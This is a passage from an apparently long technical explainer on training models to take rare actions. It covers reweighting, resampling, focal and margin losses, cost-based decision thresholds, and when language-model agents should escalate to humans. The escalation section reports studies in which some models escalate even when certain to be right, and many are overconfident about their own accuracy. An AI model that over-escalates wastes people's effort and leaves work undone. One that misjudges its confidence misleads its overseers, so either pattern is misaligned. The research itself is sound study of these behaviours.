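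If the method can tell the groups apart, it keeps training on the dangerous requests until the model fits them as well as the ordinary ones. Someone has to label the 10 dangerous requests as a group, and the model may learn little beyond them. Sagawa and colleagues found in 2019 that large image and text classifiers could fit every group's training examples almost perfectly and still fail on new examples from the worst-performing group, unless the team regularised them strongly or stopped training early.

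Tail-risk methods train on the worst outcomes, whichever requests they come from, so they don't need group labels. A common measure, conditional value at risk, is the average harm score of the worst share $\alpha$ of responses. In the example where 1% of responses score 50 and the rest score −1, the worst 5% average 9.2, so the policy that passed on the overall average would fail a limit of zero on this measure. Chaudhary and colleagues (2024) used such an objective to make language models produce less toxic text.

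A tail-risk method needs enough bad outcomes to learn from, and the worst 1% of 1,000 sampled responses is only 10. It also needs scores that identify those outcomes. The reward model that missed the hint of kidney disease scored the dangerous answer 4.6 points higher, so the method would count that answer among the best outcomes and never train on it.

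## Does repeating or up-weighting rare examples make a model learn them?

Repeating or up-weighting rare examples usually makes a model learn them sooner. But a large network that trains until it fits every example can end up behaving almost as it would have without the extra weight. Neither method adds new situations to the data.

### Resampling and reweighting

Resampling changes how often training uses each example. Random oversampling repeats rare examples, and random undersampling drops common ones. SMOTE, which Chawla and colleagues introduced in 2002, creates artificial rare examples. It takes a rare example $x$, picks one of its nearest neighbours $x'$ from the same class, and adds a point somewhere between them:

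$$x_{\text{new}} = x + u\,(x' - x), \qquad u \text{ random between 0 and 1}.$$

This suits tables of measurements better than camera images, since a blend of two photographs looks like a double exposure.

Reweighting leaves the dataset alone and multiplies the loss of some examples by a weight. On average, a weight of $k$ has the same effect as repeating an example $k$ times. Suppose training picks one of $n$ examples at random for each step, and let $g_i$ be the gradient from example $i$. If a developer puts $k$ copies of example $j$ in the dataset, the expected gradient is

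$$\frac{1}{n+k-1}\Big(k\,g_j + \sum_{i \ne j} g_i\Big).$$

With a weight of $k$, the bracket is the same but the divisor is $n$. The two expected gradients therefore point in the same direction, and changing the step size makes up for the difference in length.

Weighting makes the gradient noisier than repetition does, however, because it produces an occasional step $k$ times the ordinary size instead of many ordinary steps. With repetition, example $j$ adds $k\,|g_j|^2/(n+k-1)$ to the average squared gradient. With weighting, it adds $k^2|g_j|^2/n$, which is about $k$ times as much if $n$ is much larger than $k$.

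In the earlier example of 100,000 frames, each of the 100 stop frames needs a weight of 999 for stops to count as much as all the other frames combined. If training uses batches of 100 frames, about 90% of the batches contain no stop at all, and the rest change the network abruptly. Repeating the stop frames instead makes them about half of every batch. An, Ying and Zhu (2020), in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, give a formula for the variance of the gradient under each method. If ordinary frames and stop frames produce gradients of equal size in opposite directions, the variance is 250 times as high with weighting as with repetition.

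They also show the noise's effect in a model with one parameter and two points where training can settle. The better point suits a group that makes up 60% of the population but only 10% of the sample. Weighted training started close to the better point but jumped to the worse one within a few steps, while resampled training stayed near the better one. By their stability conditions, weighted training stays near the better point only at learning rates up to 0.33, compared with 2 for resampled training.

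Cao, Wei and colleagues (2019) note in *Learning Imbalanced Datasets with Label-Distribution-Aware Margin Loss* that oversampling often makes deep networks overfit the rare classes, and that undersampling throws away too much data when the imbalance is extreme.

### Weights based on frequency

The simplest choice is to give every behaviour the same total weight. Parekh and colleagues write this as

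$$\mathcal{L}_{eq} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e_i,$$

where $e_i$ is again the average error on behaviour $i$ and $k$ is now the number of behaviours. No behaviour's error can then exceed $k\,\mathcal{L}_{eq}$. With two behaviours and a loss of 0.001, the worst possible error is 0.002 for both, whereas ordinary training allowed an error of 1 on a behaviour with 0.1% of the data. Equal weights can't rescue a model that is too simple, though. The one-parameter policy that saw 95% right turns and 5% left turns learned to steer right everywhere. With equal weights it learns $\theta = 0$ and steers straight ahead everywhere.

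Weights can also make a policy stop more often without improving its ability to tell when it should. In the 1,000 lookalike frames, where a stop is right 10% of the time, a weight of $w$ on stops moves the predicted probability of a stop from 10% to $0.1w/(0.1w + 0.9)$. With $w = 999$, this is 99.1%. If the policy takes the most likely action, any weight above 9 makes it stop in every lookalike frame. It is no better at telling the frames apart, and its probabilities are no longer accurate. An increase in correct stops is therefore weak evidence of learning unless the developer also counts false alarms.

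Several methods use milder corrections. *Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples* (2019) assumes that each new example of a class is increasingly likely to overlap with earlier ones. It replaces the count $n$ with an effective number,

$$E_n = \frac{1-\beta^n}{1-\beta},$$

and weights each class by $1/E_n$. With $\beta = 0.999$, the 99,900 ordinary frames count as 1,000 and the 100 stop frames as 95, so a stop gets about 10.5 times the weight of an ordinary frame instead of 999 times. This makes sense for hours of near-identical motorway driving. But the formula uses only the count, so it would also treat 100 frames of a single ten-second stop as 95 separate examples.

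Margin-based losses require the correct class to win by more if it is rare. Let $z_y$ be the network's score for the correct class. Cao and colleagues subtract a margin from it during training:

$$-\ln \frac{e^{z_y - \Delta_y}}{e^{z_y - \Delta_y} + \sum_{j \ne y} e^{z_j}}, \qquad \Delta_y = \frac{C}{n_y^{1/4}}.$$

The fourth root comes from minimising a bound on the error for two classes, assuming the network classifies every training example correctly. The constant $C$ scales all the margins. The required margin is 5.6 times as large for the 100 stop frames as for the 99,900 others.

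Logit adjustment, which Menon and colleagues proposed in 2021, corrects the scores for how common each class is. *Solutions for Fine-grained and Long-tailed Snake Species Recognition in SnakeCLEF 2022* (2022) used it on a dataset with 6,472 images of the commonest snake and five of the rarest. After training, the system picks the class with the highest value of

$$z_y - \tau \ln \pi_y,$$

where $\pi_y$ is the class's share of the training data and $\tau$ sets the strength. A developer can also add $\tau \ln \pi_y$ to the scores during training, so that the network learns to compensate. *Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing* (2023) derives the rule from Bayes' theorem. With $\tau = 1$, it gives the predictions that would be right if all classes were equally common. In a lookalike frame it turns 10% into 99.1%, exactly as a weight of 999 does, but without any retraining.

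The derivation assumes that each class looks the same in training and in use. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) questions this for rare classes, because a few examples may represent a class poorly.

Wang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Loss Reweighting for Imbalance Learning as an Inverse Problem*, compared several weightings on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. They removed training pictures so that the most common class had 50, 100 or 200 times as many as the rarest. The table gives accuracy with all classes counted equally.

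| Weighting | 50 to 1 | 100 to 1 | 200 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 41.6% | 36.8% |
| Inverse of frequency | 47.7% | 38.2% | 25.3% |
| Inverse square root of frequency | 47.9% | 42.5% | 35.7% |
| Class-balanced | 48.1% | 43.3% | 39.1% |
| Focal loss | 48.7% | 42.1% | 38.2% |
| Wang and colleagues' method | 52.6% | 47.9% | 43.1% |

Full inverse-frequency weights helped a little at an imbalance of 50 to 1 and did serious damage at 200 to 1. The stop example is even more imbalanced, at 999 to 1. Wang and colleagues' own method scales each class's loss towards the average, then raises the weight of classes that appear in few training batches.

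Correcting for class frequency twice can also reduce accuracy on common classes. In *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023), a network with logit adjustment reached 26.1% accuracy on the rarest classes and 62.4% on the most common. Adding class-balanced sampling raised accuracy on the rarest classes to 31.4% but lowered it to 48.7% on the most common.

### Weights based on difficulty

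Focal loss, which Lin and colleagues introduced in 2017, ignores frequency and gives less weight to examples that the model already gets right. If the model gives the correct answer a probability of $p$, the loss is

$$-(1-p)^\gamma \ln p.$$

With $\gamma = 2$, an example predicted at 99% has a weight of 0.0001 and one predicted at 10% has a weight of 0.81. In the lookalike frames, focal loss is lowest when the policy predicts a stop with a probability of about 31%, three times the true figure, but a policy that takes the most likely action still never stops. Focal loss also gives more weight to badly predicted examples even though they may be mistakes in the data.

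Another approach compares the loss on each behaviour with a target. Training alternates between adjusting the policy and adjusting the weights $\alpha_i$, which must add up to 1:

$$\min_\theta \max_\alpha \sum_{i=1}^{k} \alpha_i\,\big(e_i - \mathcal{L}_i^{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The weights move towards the behaviour whose loss is furthest above its reference loss $\mathcal{L}_i^{\text{ref}}$, and stop changing when all the gaps are equal. Setting every reference to zero gives the worst-group training described for reward models. Re-Mix (Hejna et al., 2024) takes its reference losses from a policy trained on the original, unweighted data.

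Parekh and colleagues tested these choices on the same simulated arm as before. They began by simply repeating the scarcer demonstrations until all behaviours had equal shares. They report that this worked about as well as a dataset with equal numbers of real demonstrations, except for blocks on the right, where success was significantly lower. A switch often obstructs the arm there, and they think the policy overfitted when it needed more varied examples. (A caption in the paper describes the comparison dataset as imbalanced, which would make the result less encouraging.)

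With 10 demonstrations of the slider and 20 of the drawer, Re-Mix raised success with the slider above that of a policy trained on 15 of each, but success with the drawer fell. When there was one poor demonstration for every two good ones, success fell in all five comparisons, four of them significantly. Re-Mix had shifted weight towards the poor demonstrations. In a similar dataset for picking up blocks, their share of the total weight rose from 33% to 53%.

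The team's own method tries to find out how well the policy could learn each behaviour at best. For behaviour $i$, it repeats two steps:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \beta_1 \nabla_\theta \sum_{j=1}^{k} \alpha_j e_j(\theta), \qquad \alpha_{\text{new}} = \alpha - \beta_2 \nabla_\alpha\, e_i(\theta_{\text{new}}).$$

The policy takes a training step using the current weights on each behaviour. The method then adjusts those weights in the direction that would have made the step reduce the loss on behaviour $i$ more. This adjustment uses a meta-gradient, which is a gradient computed through the policy's training step. It can put weight on other behaviours if training on them helps with behaviour $i$. The loss on behaviour $i$ at the end of training becomes its reference loss.

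When the team applied this to the data with poor demonstrations, the weight on those demonstrations fell to about 6%. Success improved at picking up blocks, but the methods did not differ significantly on the drawer and slider. In that test, though, the minority data was what the policy should ignore. A better test for rare behaviours used only good demonstrations, with 9 for a block in the middle and 27 for each side, or 10 for the slider and 20 for the drawer. The meta-gradient method significantly improved success on all five behaviours. Re-Mix fell short for blocks on the right, and a reference of zero did not improve success for blocks in the middle, the only scarce position.

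All three methods need to know which behaviour each example belongs to. *Ess-InfoGAIL* (Fu, Tang and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to learn these groups from labels on 0.5% to 2% of the data. The methods also measure progress by how closely the policy imitates the examples, which may not reflect how well it performs the task. Parekh and colleagues compare dropping a ball into a large bin with throwing one at a moving target. The same error can be harmless in the first task but make the second fail.

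### Weights based on consequences

*Where Small Mistakes Matter* (Ciftci, Kang and colleagues, 2026) addresses that gap by giving more weight to moments where a small error more easily makes the task fail. Its measure, SCRIM (State Criticality Measure), takes three steps to compute.

1. Train an ordinary policy by behaviour cloning and freeze it.
2. Use reinforcement learning to train an adversary that adds a small disturbance $\delta$ to each of the policy's actions and tries to make the task fail. Alongside it, train a critic $\bar{Q}(s, a)$, whose value is higher when failure is more likely after action $a$ in state $s$.
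3. Score each demonstrated state by how much the worst small disturbance to the demonstrator's action $\pi_E(s)$ raises the critic's value:

$$C_\epsilon(s) = \max_{|\delta_j| \le \epsilon_j} \bar{Q}\big(s, \pi_E(s) + \delta\big) - \bar{Q}\big(s, \pi_E(s)\big).$$

In practice, the trained adversary supplies the disturbance. In a hammer task, the score peaks just before the grasp, while the gripper is lining up with the handle. A slight misalignment at that moment makes the hammer fall, although nothing dramatic is happening. Wen and colleagues' changepoint weights would instead emphasise a sudden change in the demonstrator's action, whether or not it mattered.

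The team trained new policies on four simulated tasks, sampling high-scoring states more often. They compared SCRIM with equal weights and four other scores. Two of these were simple rules, one favouring states close to the object and the other favouring states with small movements. The other two used a critic's estimates of success, measuring either how much the estimates varied between random actions or how far the best action's estimate was above the average. The table gives success rates over 100 attempts.

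| Weighting | Stack cubes | Turn faucet | Insert peg | Hammer nail | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 68% | 39% | 26% | 61% | 48.5% |
| Closeness to object | 4% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 2.0% |
| Small movements | 41% | 21% | 5% | 69% | 34.0% |
| Variation between actions | 77% | 45% | 10% | 65% | 49.2% |
| Best action against average | 74% | 33% | 10% | 67% | 46.0% |
| SCRIM | 91% | 47% | 25% | 83% | 61.5% |

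A poor choice of weights can be much worse than no weighting. Selecting data with SCRIM also helped. Policies trained on the quarter of the states it picked succeeded in 54% of attempts, compared with 47% for a random quarter and 48.5% for the full dataset.

On a real robot arm, weighting by SCRIM raised the success rate from 56% to 76% at stacking cubes and from 56% to 88% at hanging a roll of tape on a hook. These are gains of five and eight successes in 25 attempts, so their size is uncertain. The adversary needed 50 practice runs for stacking and 150 for hanging. When the team used the same number of runs to teach the robot corrections by reinforcement learning, the success rate was 60% at stacking and 4% at hanging.

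To check that the scores identify the right moments, the team let the adversary disturb only the highest-scoring 10% of steps in the hammer task. Success fell by 20 percentage points, compared with 1 point when it disturbed random steps. The weights didn't improve peg insertion, plausibly because the ordinary policy's errors in that task were no larger at critical moments than at other times, so there was little to correct.

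SCRIM may be less useful for emergency stops. It measures the effect of small errors, and failing to brake for a child in the road is a large one. If braking slightly less hard would still stop the car in time, the state could get a low score even though failing to brake would be disastrous. The adversary also has to encounter the hazard during its practice runs. The definition of failure has to include the harm, or a robot that ignores a reason to stop and finishes its task would count as a success.

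### Why weights can stop mattering

The main objection to all these weights comes from Byrd and Lipton's *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018). They trained networks to tell cats from dogs and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test pictures the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, that number was no longer clearly related to the weights. Networks trained with different class weights agreed on 82% of test pictures, compared with 78% for networks with the same class weights but different random starting points.

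The reason lies in how the loss behaves once a network classifies every training example correctly. Let $m$ be the lead of the correct class's score over the other. For a large lead, the loss on an example with weight $w$ is approximately

$$w\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m - \ln w)}.$$

A weight of 256 therefore has the same effect as reducing the lead by 5.5. The network can keep lowering its loss by making all its scores larger, and when typical leads reach 100 or more, a difference of 5.5 hardly matters. For simple linear networks, Soudry and colleagues had proved that the boundary between the classes ends up as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. Its position depends only on where the examples are, so weighting or repeating them doesn't change it.

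Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, trained networks to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Nearly all the blond people were women. Blond men were the rarest group, and the team weighted the groups so that each counted equally. The smallest network had an error rate of 25.6% on its worst group. The largest networks made no errors on the training data, but got more than 60% of the worst group wrong on new pictures.

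They argue that a large network tends towards the solution that requires memorising the fewest examples. It can use gender as a shortcut for hair colour and memorise the few blond men, or learn to recognise hair and memorise the many pictures where the hair is hard to judge. The shortcut requires less memorising if the majority is large and it is more reliable than the real feature. In simulations, larger networks did worse on the rare groups only when both conditions held.

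An emergency stop could easily meet both conditions. Continuing the previous action is a very reliable shortcut in driving, and a large network can readily memorise 100 stop frames.

Dropping common examples does change the solution, because it makes the shortcut less useful. When Sagawa and colleagues cut every group to the size of the smallest, leaving 3.4% of the data, a large network's worst-group error fell to 15.1%, and its average error was 11.1%, about the same as the small network's. But a balanced version of the driving example would contain only 100 stop frames and 100 others, which is too few to learn to drive from.

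### When weighting still works

Weighting the examples still has an effect if training ends before the network has fitted all of them. In Zhao and Thrampoulidis's experiment with handwritten digits, weighting let the network separate all four classes by about step 70 instead of step 183. In their theory, weighting each class by the inverse square root of its frequency is enough for the network to learn all the classes at the same speed. The stop frames would then get a weight of about 32 instead of 999.

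Language model training often stops early in this sense. Byrd and Lipton found that when the weights were extreme, the predictions of BERT, an early language model, took over 100 passes through the data to settle. Developers usually fine-tuned BERT for only three or four passes. Weights should therefore affect ordinary fine-tuning and the single-pass training of reward models.

Byrd and Lipton found that weight decay, or L2 regularisation, which keeps the scores from growing without limit, also preserved some of the effect of up-weighting. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, did the same, but dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not. Byrd and Lipton object that the effect of an example's weight then depends on the strength of an unrelated setting, so the developer has no principled way to choose either.

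A network that is too small to fit every example has to make errors somewhere, and the example weights determine where. A large network can fit even data that looks contradictory. No policy could be right in all 1,000 lookalike frames if they were identical, but real frames differ in tiny details, and the network can memorise which ones had a stop. When Byrd and Lipton deliberately mislabelled 5% of their pictures, the networks still fitted them all and the weights still had little effect.

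Later work has mostly refined the objection. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, explained mathematically why the effect fades. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) found that weighting works well when a developer retrains only the last layer of a trained network. The best weights depend on how many dimensions that layer effectively uses relative to the number of examples, and they outperformed weights based on the usual ratio of class frequencies.

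Cao and colleagues found that training works better without example weights at first, adding them only later at a lower learning rate, because the network learns more useful features that way. The effect of their margins may also last longer than that of example weights, because they fix the lengths of the last layer's inputs and weight vectors, which keeps the scores within bounds. If the scores could grow indefinitely, the effect of a fixed margin would fade too.

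### What no weight can supply

Repeating ten examples a thousand times doesn't add any situations beyond the original ten. Zhu and colleagues found that showing their simulated robot the scarce demonstrations more often barely changed its average success. Ciftci and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for SCRIM, which can only emphasise recoveries that are already in the data. SMOTE creates artificial examples, but these also stay between the real ones.

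In the driving example, all 100 stop frames may come from one ten-second event. With 999 copies of each, stops would make up half the dataset, and they would all show the same road, light and hazard.

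## How should the cost of a missed stop be weighed against the cost of a false alarm?

A system should take a rare action when the expected cost of taking it is lower than the expected cost of carrying on. If a missed stop is much worse than a false alarm, this can mean stopping when the risk is only 2%. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out this rule for choosing between two actions and recommends training the system as usual, then applying the rule when it makes decisions.

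### The threshold

Let $p$ be the probability that a stop is right, $c_M$ the cost of a miss and $c_F$ the cost of a false alarm, and suppose that correct actions cost nothing. Continuing then has an expected cost of $p\,c_M$, and stopping has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_F$. Stopping is cheaper if

$$p\,c_M > (1-p)\,c_F, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad p > \frac{c_F}{c_F + c_M}.$$

The fraction on the right is the decision threshold, and it depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If the costs are equal, the threshold is 50%, which means taking the more likely action. If a miss costs 50 times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%.

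In the earlier example of 100,000 frames, a system that takes the most likely action misses all 100 stops. If a missed stop costs 50 and a false alarm costs 1, the total cost is 5,000. With a 2% threshold, the best possible policy stops in all 1,000 lookalike frames, where it predicts a 10% risk. This produces 900 false alarms and no missed stops, so the cost falls to 900 without any retraining. A microphone that helped tell the frames apart could save at most that 900.

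Changing the threshold doesn't help if the policy hasn't learned which frames call for a stop, though. A policy that has learned only the base rate predicts 0.1% in every frame, so it would never stop with a 2% threshold and would stop in all 100,000 frames with a threshold below 0.1%.

The example also assigns a cost to each frame separately. At ten frames a second, one second of needless braking is counted as ten false alarms, so a developer should assign costs to whole stops instead.

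A correct stop usually costs something too, such as a delay. If every stop costs 1, right or wrong, and a miss costs 50, the threshold is exactly 1/50. Elkan warns that developers easily get these costs wrong by measuring them from different starting points. The cost table for a well-known German loan dataset charges the bank 1 for refusing a good customer and nothing for refusing a bad one, although the bank's cash flow is the same in both cases.

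Costs can also vary from case to case. In Elkan's credit-card example, refusing a legitimate payment costs $20 in customer annoyance and refusing a fraudulent one gains $20. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, while approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. On these figures, the bank should refuse a $20 payment if the probability of fraud is above 34%, but a $1,000 payment if it is above 4%. A fast car may likewise need a lower threshold for braking hard than a slow one because a collision would be worse, but needless hard braking is also more dangerous at speed.

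### Costs in the loss or in the decision

A developer can instead use the costs as training weights, $c_M$ for each stop frame and $c_F$ for every other frame. As with the frequency-based weights described earlier, this shifts the ideal prediction from the true probability $p$ to

$$q = \frac{c_M\,p}{c_M\,p + c_F\,(1-p)}.$$

This $q$ exceeds 50% exactly when $p$ exceeds $c_F/(c_F + c_M)$. So in theory, if a policy is trained with cost weights and takes the most likely action, it makes the same decisions as an ordinary policy that uses the cost threshold. Elkan proved the corresponding rule for resampling, which at a cost ratio of 50 would keep one in 50 of the frames without a stop, or 1,998 of 99,900.

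Using both the weights and the lower threshold counts the costs twice. With weights of 50 to 1 and a 2% threshold, the policy would stop wherever the true risk exceeded 0.04%. Even a policy that predicts only the base rate would then stop in every frame.

Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues, in *Predict-then-optimize or predict-and-optimize?*, measured how much this matters on nine datasets from fraud detection, marketing, customer retention and lending. The table shows the average share of costs saved relative to always acting or never acting, whichever cost less. Gradient boosting combines many small decision trees.

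| Model and training loss | Saved with a 50% threshold | Saved with a cost threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, ordinary | 6% | 36% |
| Logistic regression, cost-weighted | 37% | 14% |
| Neural network, ordinary | 12% | 41% |
| Neural network, cost-weighted | 40% | 13% |
| Gradient boosting, ordinary | 13% | 41% |
| Gradient boosting, cost-weighted | 32% | 30% |

The choice of threshold mattered more than the choice of loss. With the right threshold, cost-sensitive training helped only logistic regression, the least flexible of the three models, and only slightly.

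Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010), in *Maximum Likelihood in Cost-Sensitive Learning*, explain that if a model can represent the true probabilities, ordinary training followed by a threshold based on the costs leads to the lowest possible cost as the data grow. If it can't, the best fit depends on the costs. In their example, a straight line separates two overlapping clouds of points. The best line shifts and turns as the cost ratio changes, but changing the threshold can only shift the line.

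Dmochowski and colleagues compared two models on records of 1,000 loan applicants. Their cost-weighted model earned an average of 19.8 Deutsche Marks per applicant, compared with 3.0 for an ordinary model with a cost threshold. Both averages were very uncertain, but a pairwise test favoured weighting, so they prefer it for simple models. They also warn that when there are few costly examples, the effective size of the dataset is closer to the number of those examples than to the total.

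For deep networks, there is evidence against weighting the training loss by the cost of each error. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, with a miss costing 99 times as much as a false alarm. They trained one set of networks with the weighted loss and another normally, then adjusted the second set's predictions for the costs. The normally trained networks did better in every run and at every stage of training, even when both sets were scored by the weighted loss.

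Their explanation is that heavy weights reduce what a network gains by learning. Weights of 99 to 1 turn a 10% chance of pneumonia into a prediction of 92%, and a 50% chance into 99%. Telling a doubtful scan from a likely one then changes the loss very little. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) likewise reports no consistent benefit from cost-weighted training on real datasets. (Weights can also lose their effect in large networks that fit every example, as Byrd and Lipton found.)

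A developer with a flexible network and enough data should therefore usually train it normally and account for the costs in the decision threshold. The developer can also then change the costs without retraining. However, the threshold depends on accurate probabilities. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) points out that a fixed cost threshold can't guarantee error rates if the model is overconfident.

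One alternative is to choose the threshold that gives the lowest cost on data held back from training. Sheng and Ling found in *Thresholding for Making Classifiers Cost-sensitive* that this beat the formula on nine of twelve datasets. The method needs enough examples of the rare action in the held-back data, and developers of emergency stops tend to lack them.

### When should a language model escalate?

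The same reasoning tells an agent when to hand a decision to a human. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, let $p$ be the agent's probability of being right, $c_\ell$ the labour cost of escalating and $c_w$ the cost of acting wrongly. Acting has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_w$, so the agent should escalate if

$$p < 1 - \frac{c_\ell}{c_w}.$$

If an error is four times as bad as an escalation, the agent should act only when it is at least 75% likely to be right. If an error is 50 times as bad, the agent should be at least 98% likely to be right. An agent that overestimates its accuracy by 10 percentage points behaves as though its threshold were 10 points lower.

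The researchers tested eight models from four families on records of human decisions. The models had to predict whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer. Each model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate. In most tests, the prompt also included information about how likely the prediction was to be correct, such as a statement that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700.

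All the models escalated less as the stated accuracy rose, but some escalated far more than others at the same accuracy. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju estimated each model's implicit threshold, the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time. It ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, which would mostly escalate even if they were certain to be right. The prompts in this test gave no costs, so no single threshold was correct. But by the formula, 53% is right if an error costs about twice as much as an escalation, GPT-5-nano's 91% is right if it costs 11 times as much, and no cost ratio justifies a threshold above 100%.

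Model size didn't predict the threshold either. The larger Qwen3.5 model had a higher threshold than the smaller one (81% versus 56%), but for GPT-5 the smaller model's threshold was higher. None of these models is among today's best, so the spread is more informative than the exact figures.

To estimate the models' confidence in their own accuracy, the team removed the signal and found the stated accuracy that had produced the same escalation rate. By this indirect measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). GPT-5-mini's estimated confidence averaged 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but in individual conditions the estimate ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high.

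The team then tried telling two models that a wrong action is four times as bad as escalating, and letting them reason for longer. The table shows how often each model's choice matched the 75% rule.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy signal only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| With costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| With more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| With both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs hardly helped Qwen unless it could also reason about them. GPT-5-mini improved when given only the costs, perhaps because even its lowest setting includes some reasoning.

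Supervised fine-tuning worked best. The team trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that showed how to get the accuracy from the signal, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with 1. The trained model chose correctly in at least 98% of cases in every test, including on the film data, which were not used in training.

Without the accuracy signal, however, the model was right only about 84% of the time. Fine-tuning had taught it to use a probability but not to estimate one, so it still did the arithmetic correctly but with a made-up accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. The 84% figure overstates how well it did, because it pools cost ratios from 2 to 50. At a ratio of 50, any accuracy between 75% and 85% leads to escalation, so a poor guess does no harm. At a ratio of 4, where the guess mattered, the model was right in only 48% to 68% of cases.

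### When the human can be wrong

The escalation rule assumes that the human is always right, but in Austin the remote assistant was wrong. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, use an approach called learning to defer, which trains a model to account for the expert's mistakes. If all errors are equally bad and the expert's time is free, the best rule is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model's best answer.

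Their method adds one output, "defer", to an ordinary classifier. Let $s_y$ be the share of probability that the network gives to the correct answer and $s_d$ the share it gives to deferring. The loss on an example is

$$-\ln s_y - \mathbb{1}[\text{expert was right}]\,\ln s_d,$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the expert was right and 0 otherwise. If the model's best answer has a 70% chance of being right and the expert has a 90% chance, the ideal outputs are 0.7/1.9, or 37%, for that answer and 0.9/1.9, or 47%, for deferring, so the system defers. The method needs records of the expert's decisions, but not the expert's reasons or extra information.

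A developer could also train the classifier first and compare its confidence with the expert's afterwards. Mozannar and Sontag argue that when data or model capacity is limited, it is better to train the classifier together with the rule for deferring to the expert, because the classifier can then leave some cases to the expert and concentrate on the rest. With 2,000 training images and a simulated expert who knew half the categories perfectly, joint training reached 70% accuracy, compared with 62% for separate training.

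The benefit can require much more human work. In a test with an expert simulated from real people's labels, the jointly trained system was right 96.3% of the time but deferred 48% of the images to the expert. The separately trained system was right 95.1% of the time and deferred 21%. The expert alone would have been right 95.2% of the time. The method allows a penalty for each deferral, which would reduce the number of deferrals.

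Rare actions pose a further problem because the basic loss counts a missed emergency the same as any other error. Mozannar and Sontag also give a version with unequal costs, but it still needs enough records of how experts handle emergencies. Later work has added multiple experts. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) also notes that the original loss does not guarantee that training will find a perfect combination of model and deferral rule, even if the chosen type of model contains one.

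Newer research considers when to escalate during a task. In Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, a small model updates its estimate of success as it writes and can hand over to a stronger model at any point. If the stronger model is right with probability $q$, the small model should escalate at the end of its work if its own chance of success is below

$$q - \frac{c_\ell}{c_w}.$$

With a perfect helper and a cost ratio of 50, the agent should again ask for help when its confidence is below 98%. If the helper is right only 90% of the time, that threshold drops to 88%, so the agent should ask less often. Earlier in the task, it can be worth waiting for more evidence before asking. In a simulation, the best schedule escalated 40% of tasks and reached 96.0% accuracy, while a rule that ignored the value of waiting escalated 68% and reached 93.4%.

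Shaikh also proves that the average error in the estimated chance of success limits the extra cost of a mistaken escalation decision. Confident mistakes are the main danger. When 30% of the simulated failures looked like successes, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7% and the model escalated less often. Most of these results come from simulation, although a first test with two coding models confirmed two of three predictions.

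### Who sets the costs?

Autor and colleagues note that the engineer who builds a diagnostic system may follow the preferences of the doctors who use it, the hospital that buys it or the software company that employs the engineer. Their list omits the patient, who suffers most from a missed pneumonia. School buses create a similar conflict, since a needless stop delays the operator and its passengers, while a missed stop endangers a child.

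Some harms, such as a death, have no agreed price, but a developer can set the threshold without one. The developer only has to decide how many needless stops are worth accepting to prevent one missed stop. Every threshold implies such a ratio, even if the developer never chose one. For example, a 50% threshold treats a missed stop as no worse than a needless one.

People can disagree widely about the ratio and still agree on the action. In the lookalike frames, stopping is the better choice at any ratio above 9. But at a ratio of 10,000, the threshold for stopping is a probability of 0.01%, and a dataset with 100 stops is too small to check whether predictions that low are accurate.

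A law can settle part of the question. The Texas rule on school buses applies however long the delay, but it doesn't specify what an automated car should do if it is only 10% sure that a bus's signals are on.

Some decisions may belong with a human however likely a model is to be right. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave six models dilemmas about whom an autonomous car should save, the models escalated between 68% and 100% of them, and the accuracy signal made little difference for most models.

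False alarms can also do more harm as they accumulate. Suppose the system in the driving example alerts a human in all 1,000 lookalike frames. Nine in ten alerts are false, so the human may stop paying attention. If the human ignores half of the alerts at random, 50 necessary stops are missed and the total cost rises from 900 to 3,400. Because each false alarm also makes a later miss more likely, the developer should set a higher alert threshold than the interruption alone would justify.

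Developers can also start from the number of alarms people can handle. *Imbalanced Classification under Capacity Constraints* (2026) compares two ways to do this. One sets the threshold after training so that the alarms stay within the limit, which works with any existing model. The other takes the limit into account when tuning the model, and it did better across the tested range of class imbalance. Neither method tests whether the limit is safe. If people can check only 500 of the 1,000 lookalike frames, they will miss about 50 stops.

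### When the action is text

A driving policy can output the probability of a stop directly, but a language model can word a refusal or a request for help in many ways. Because the probability of refusing or asking for help is spread over all those possible texts, the developer has no single number to compare with a threshold.

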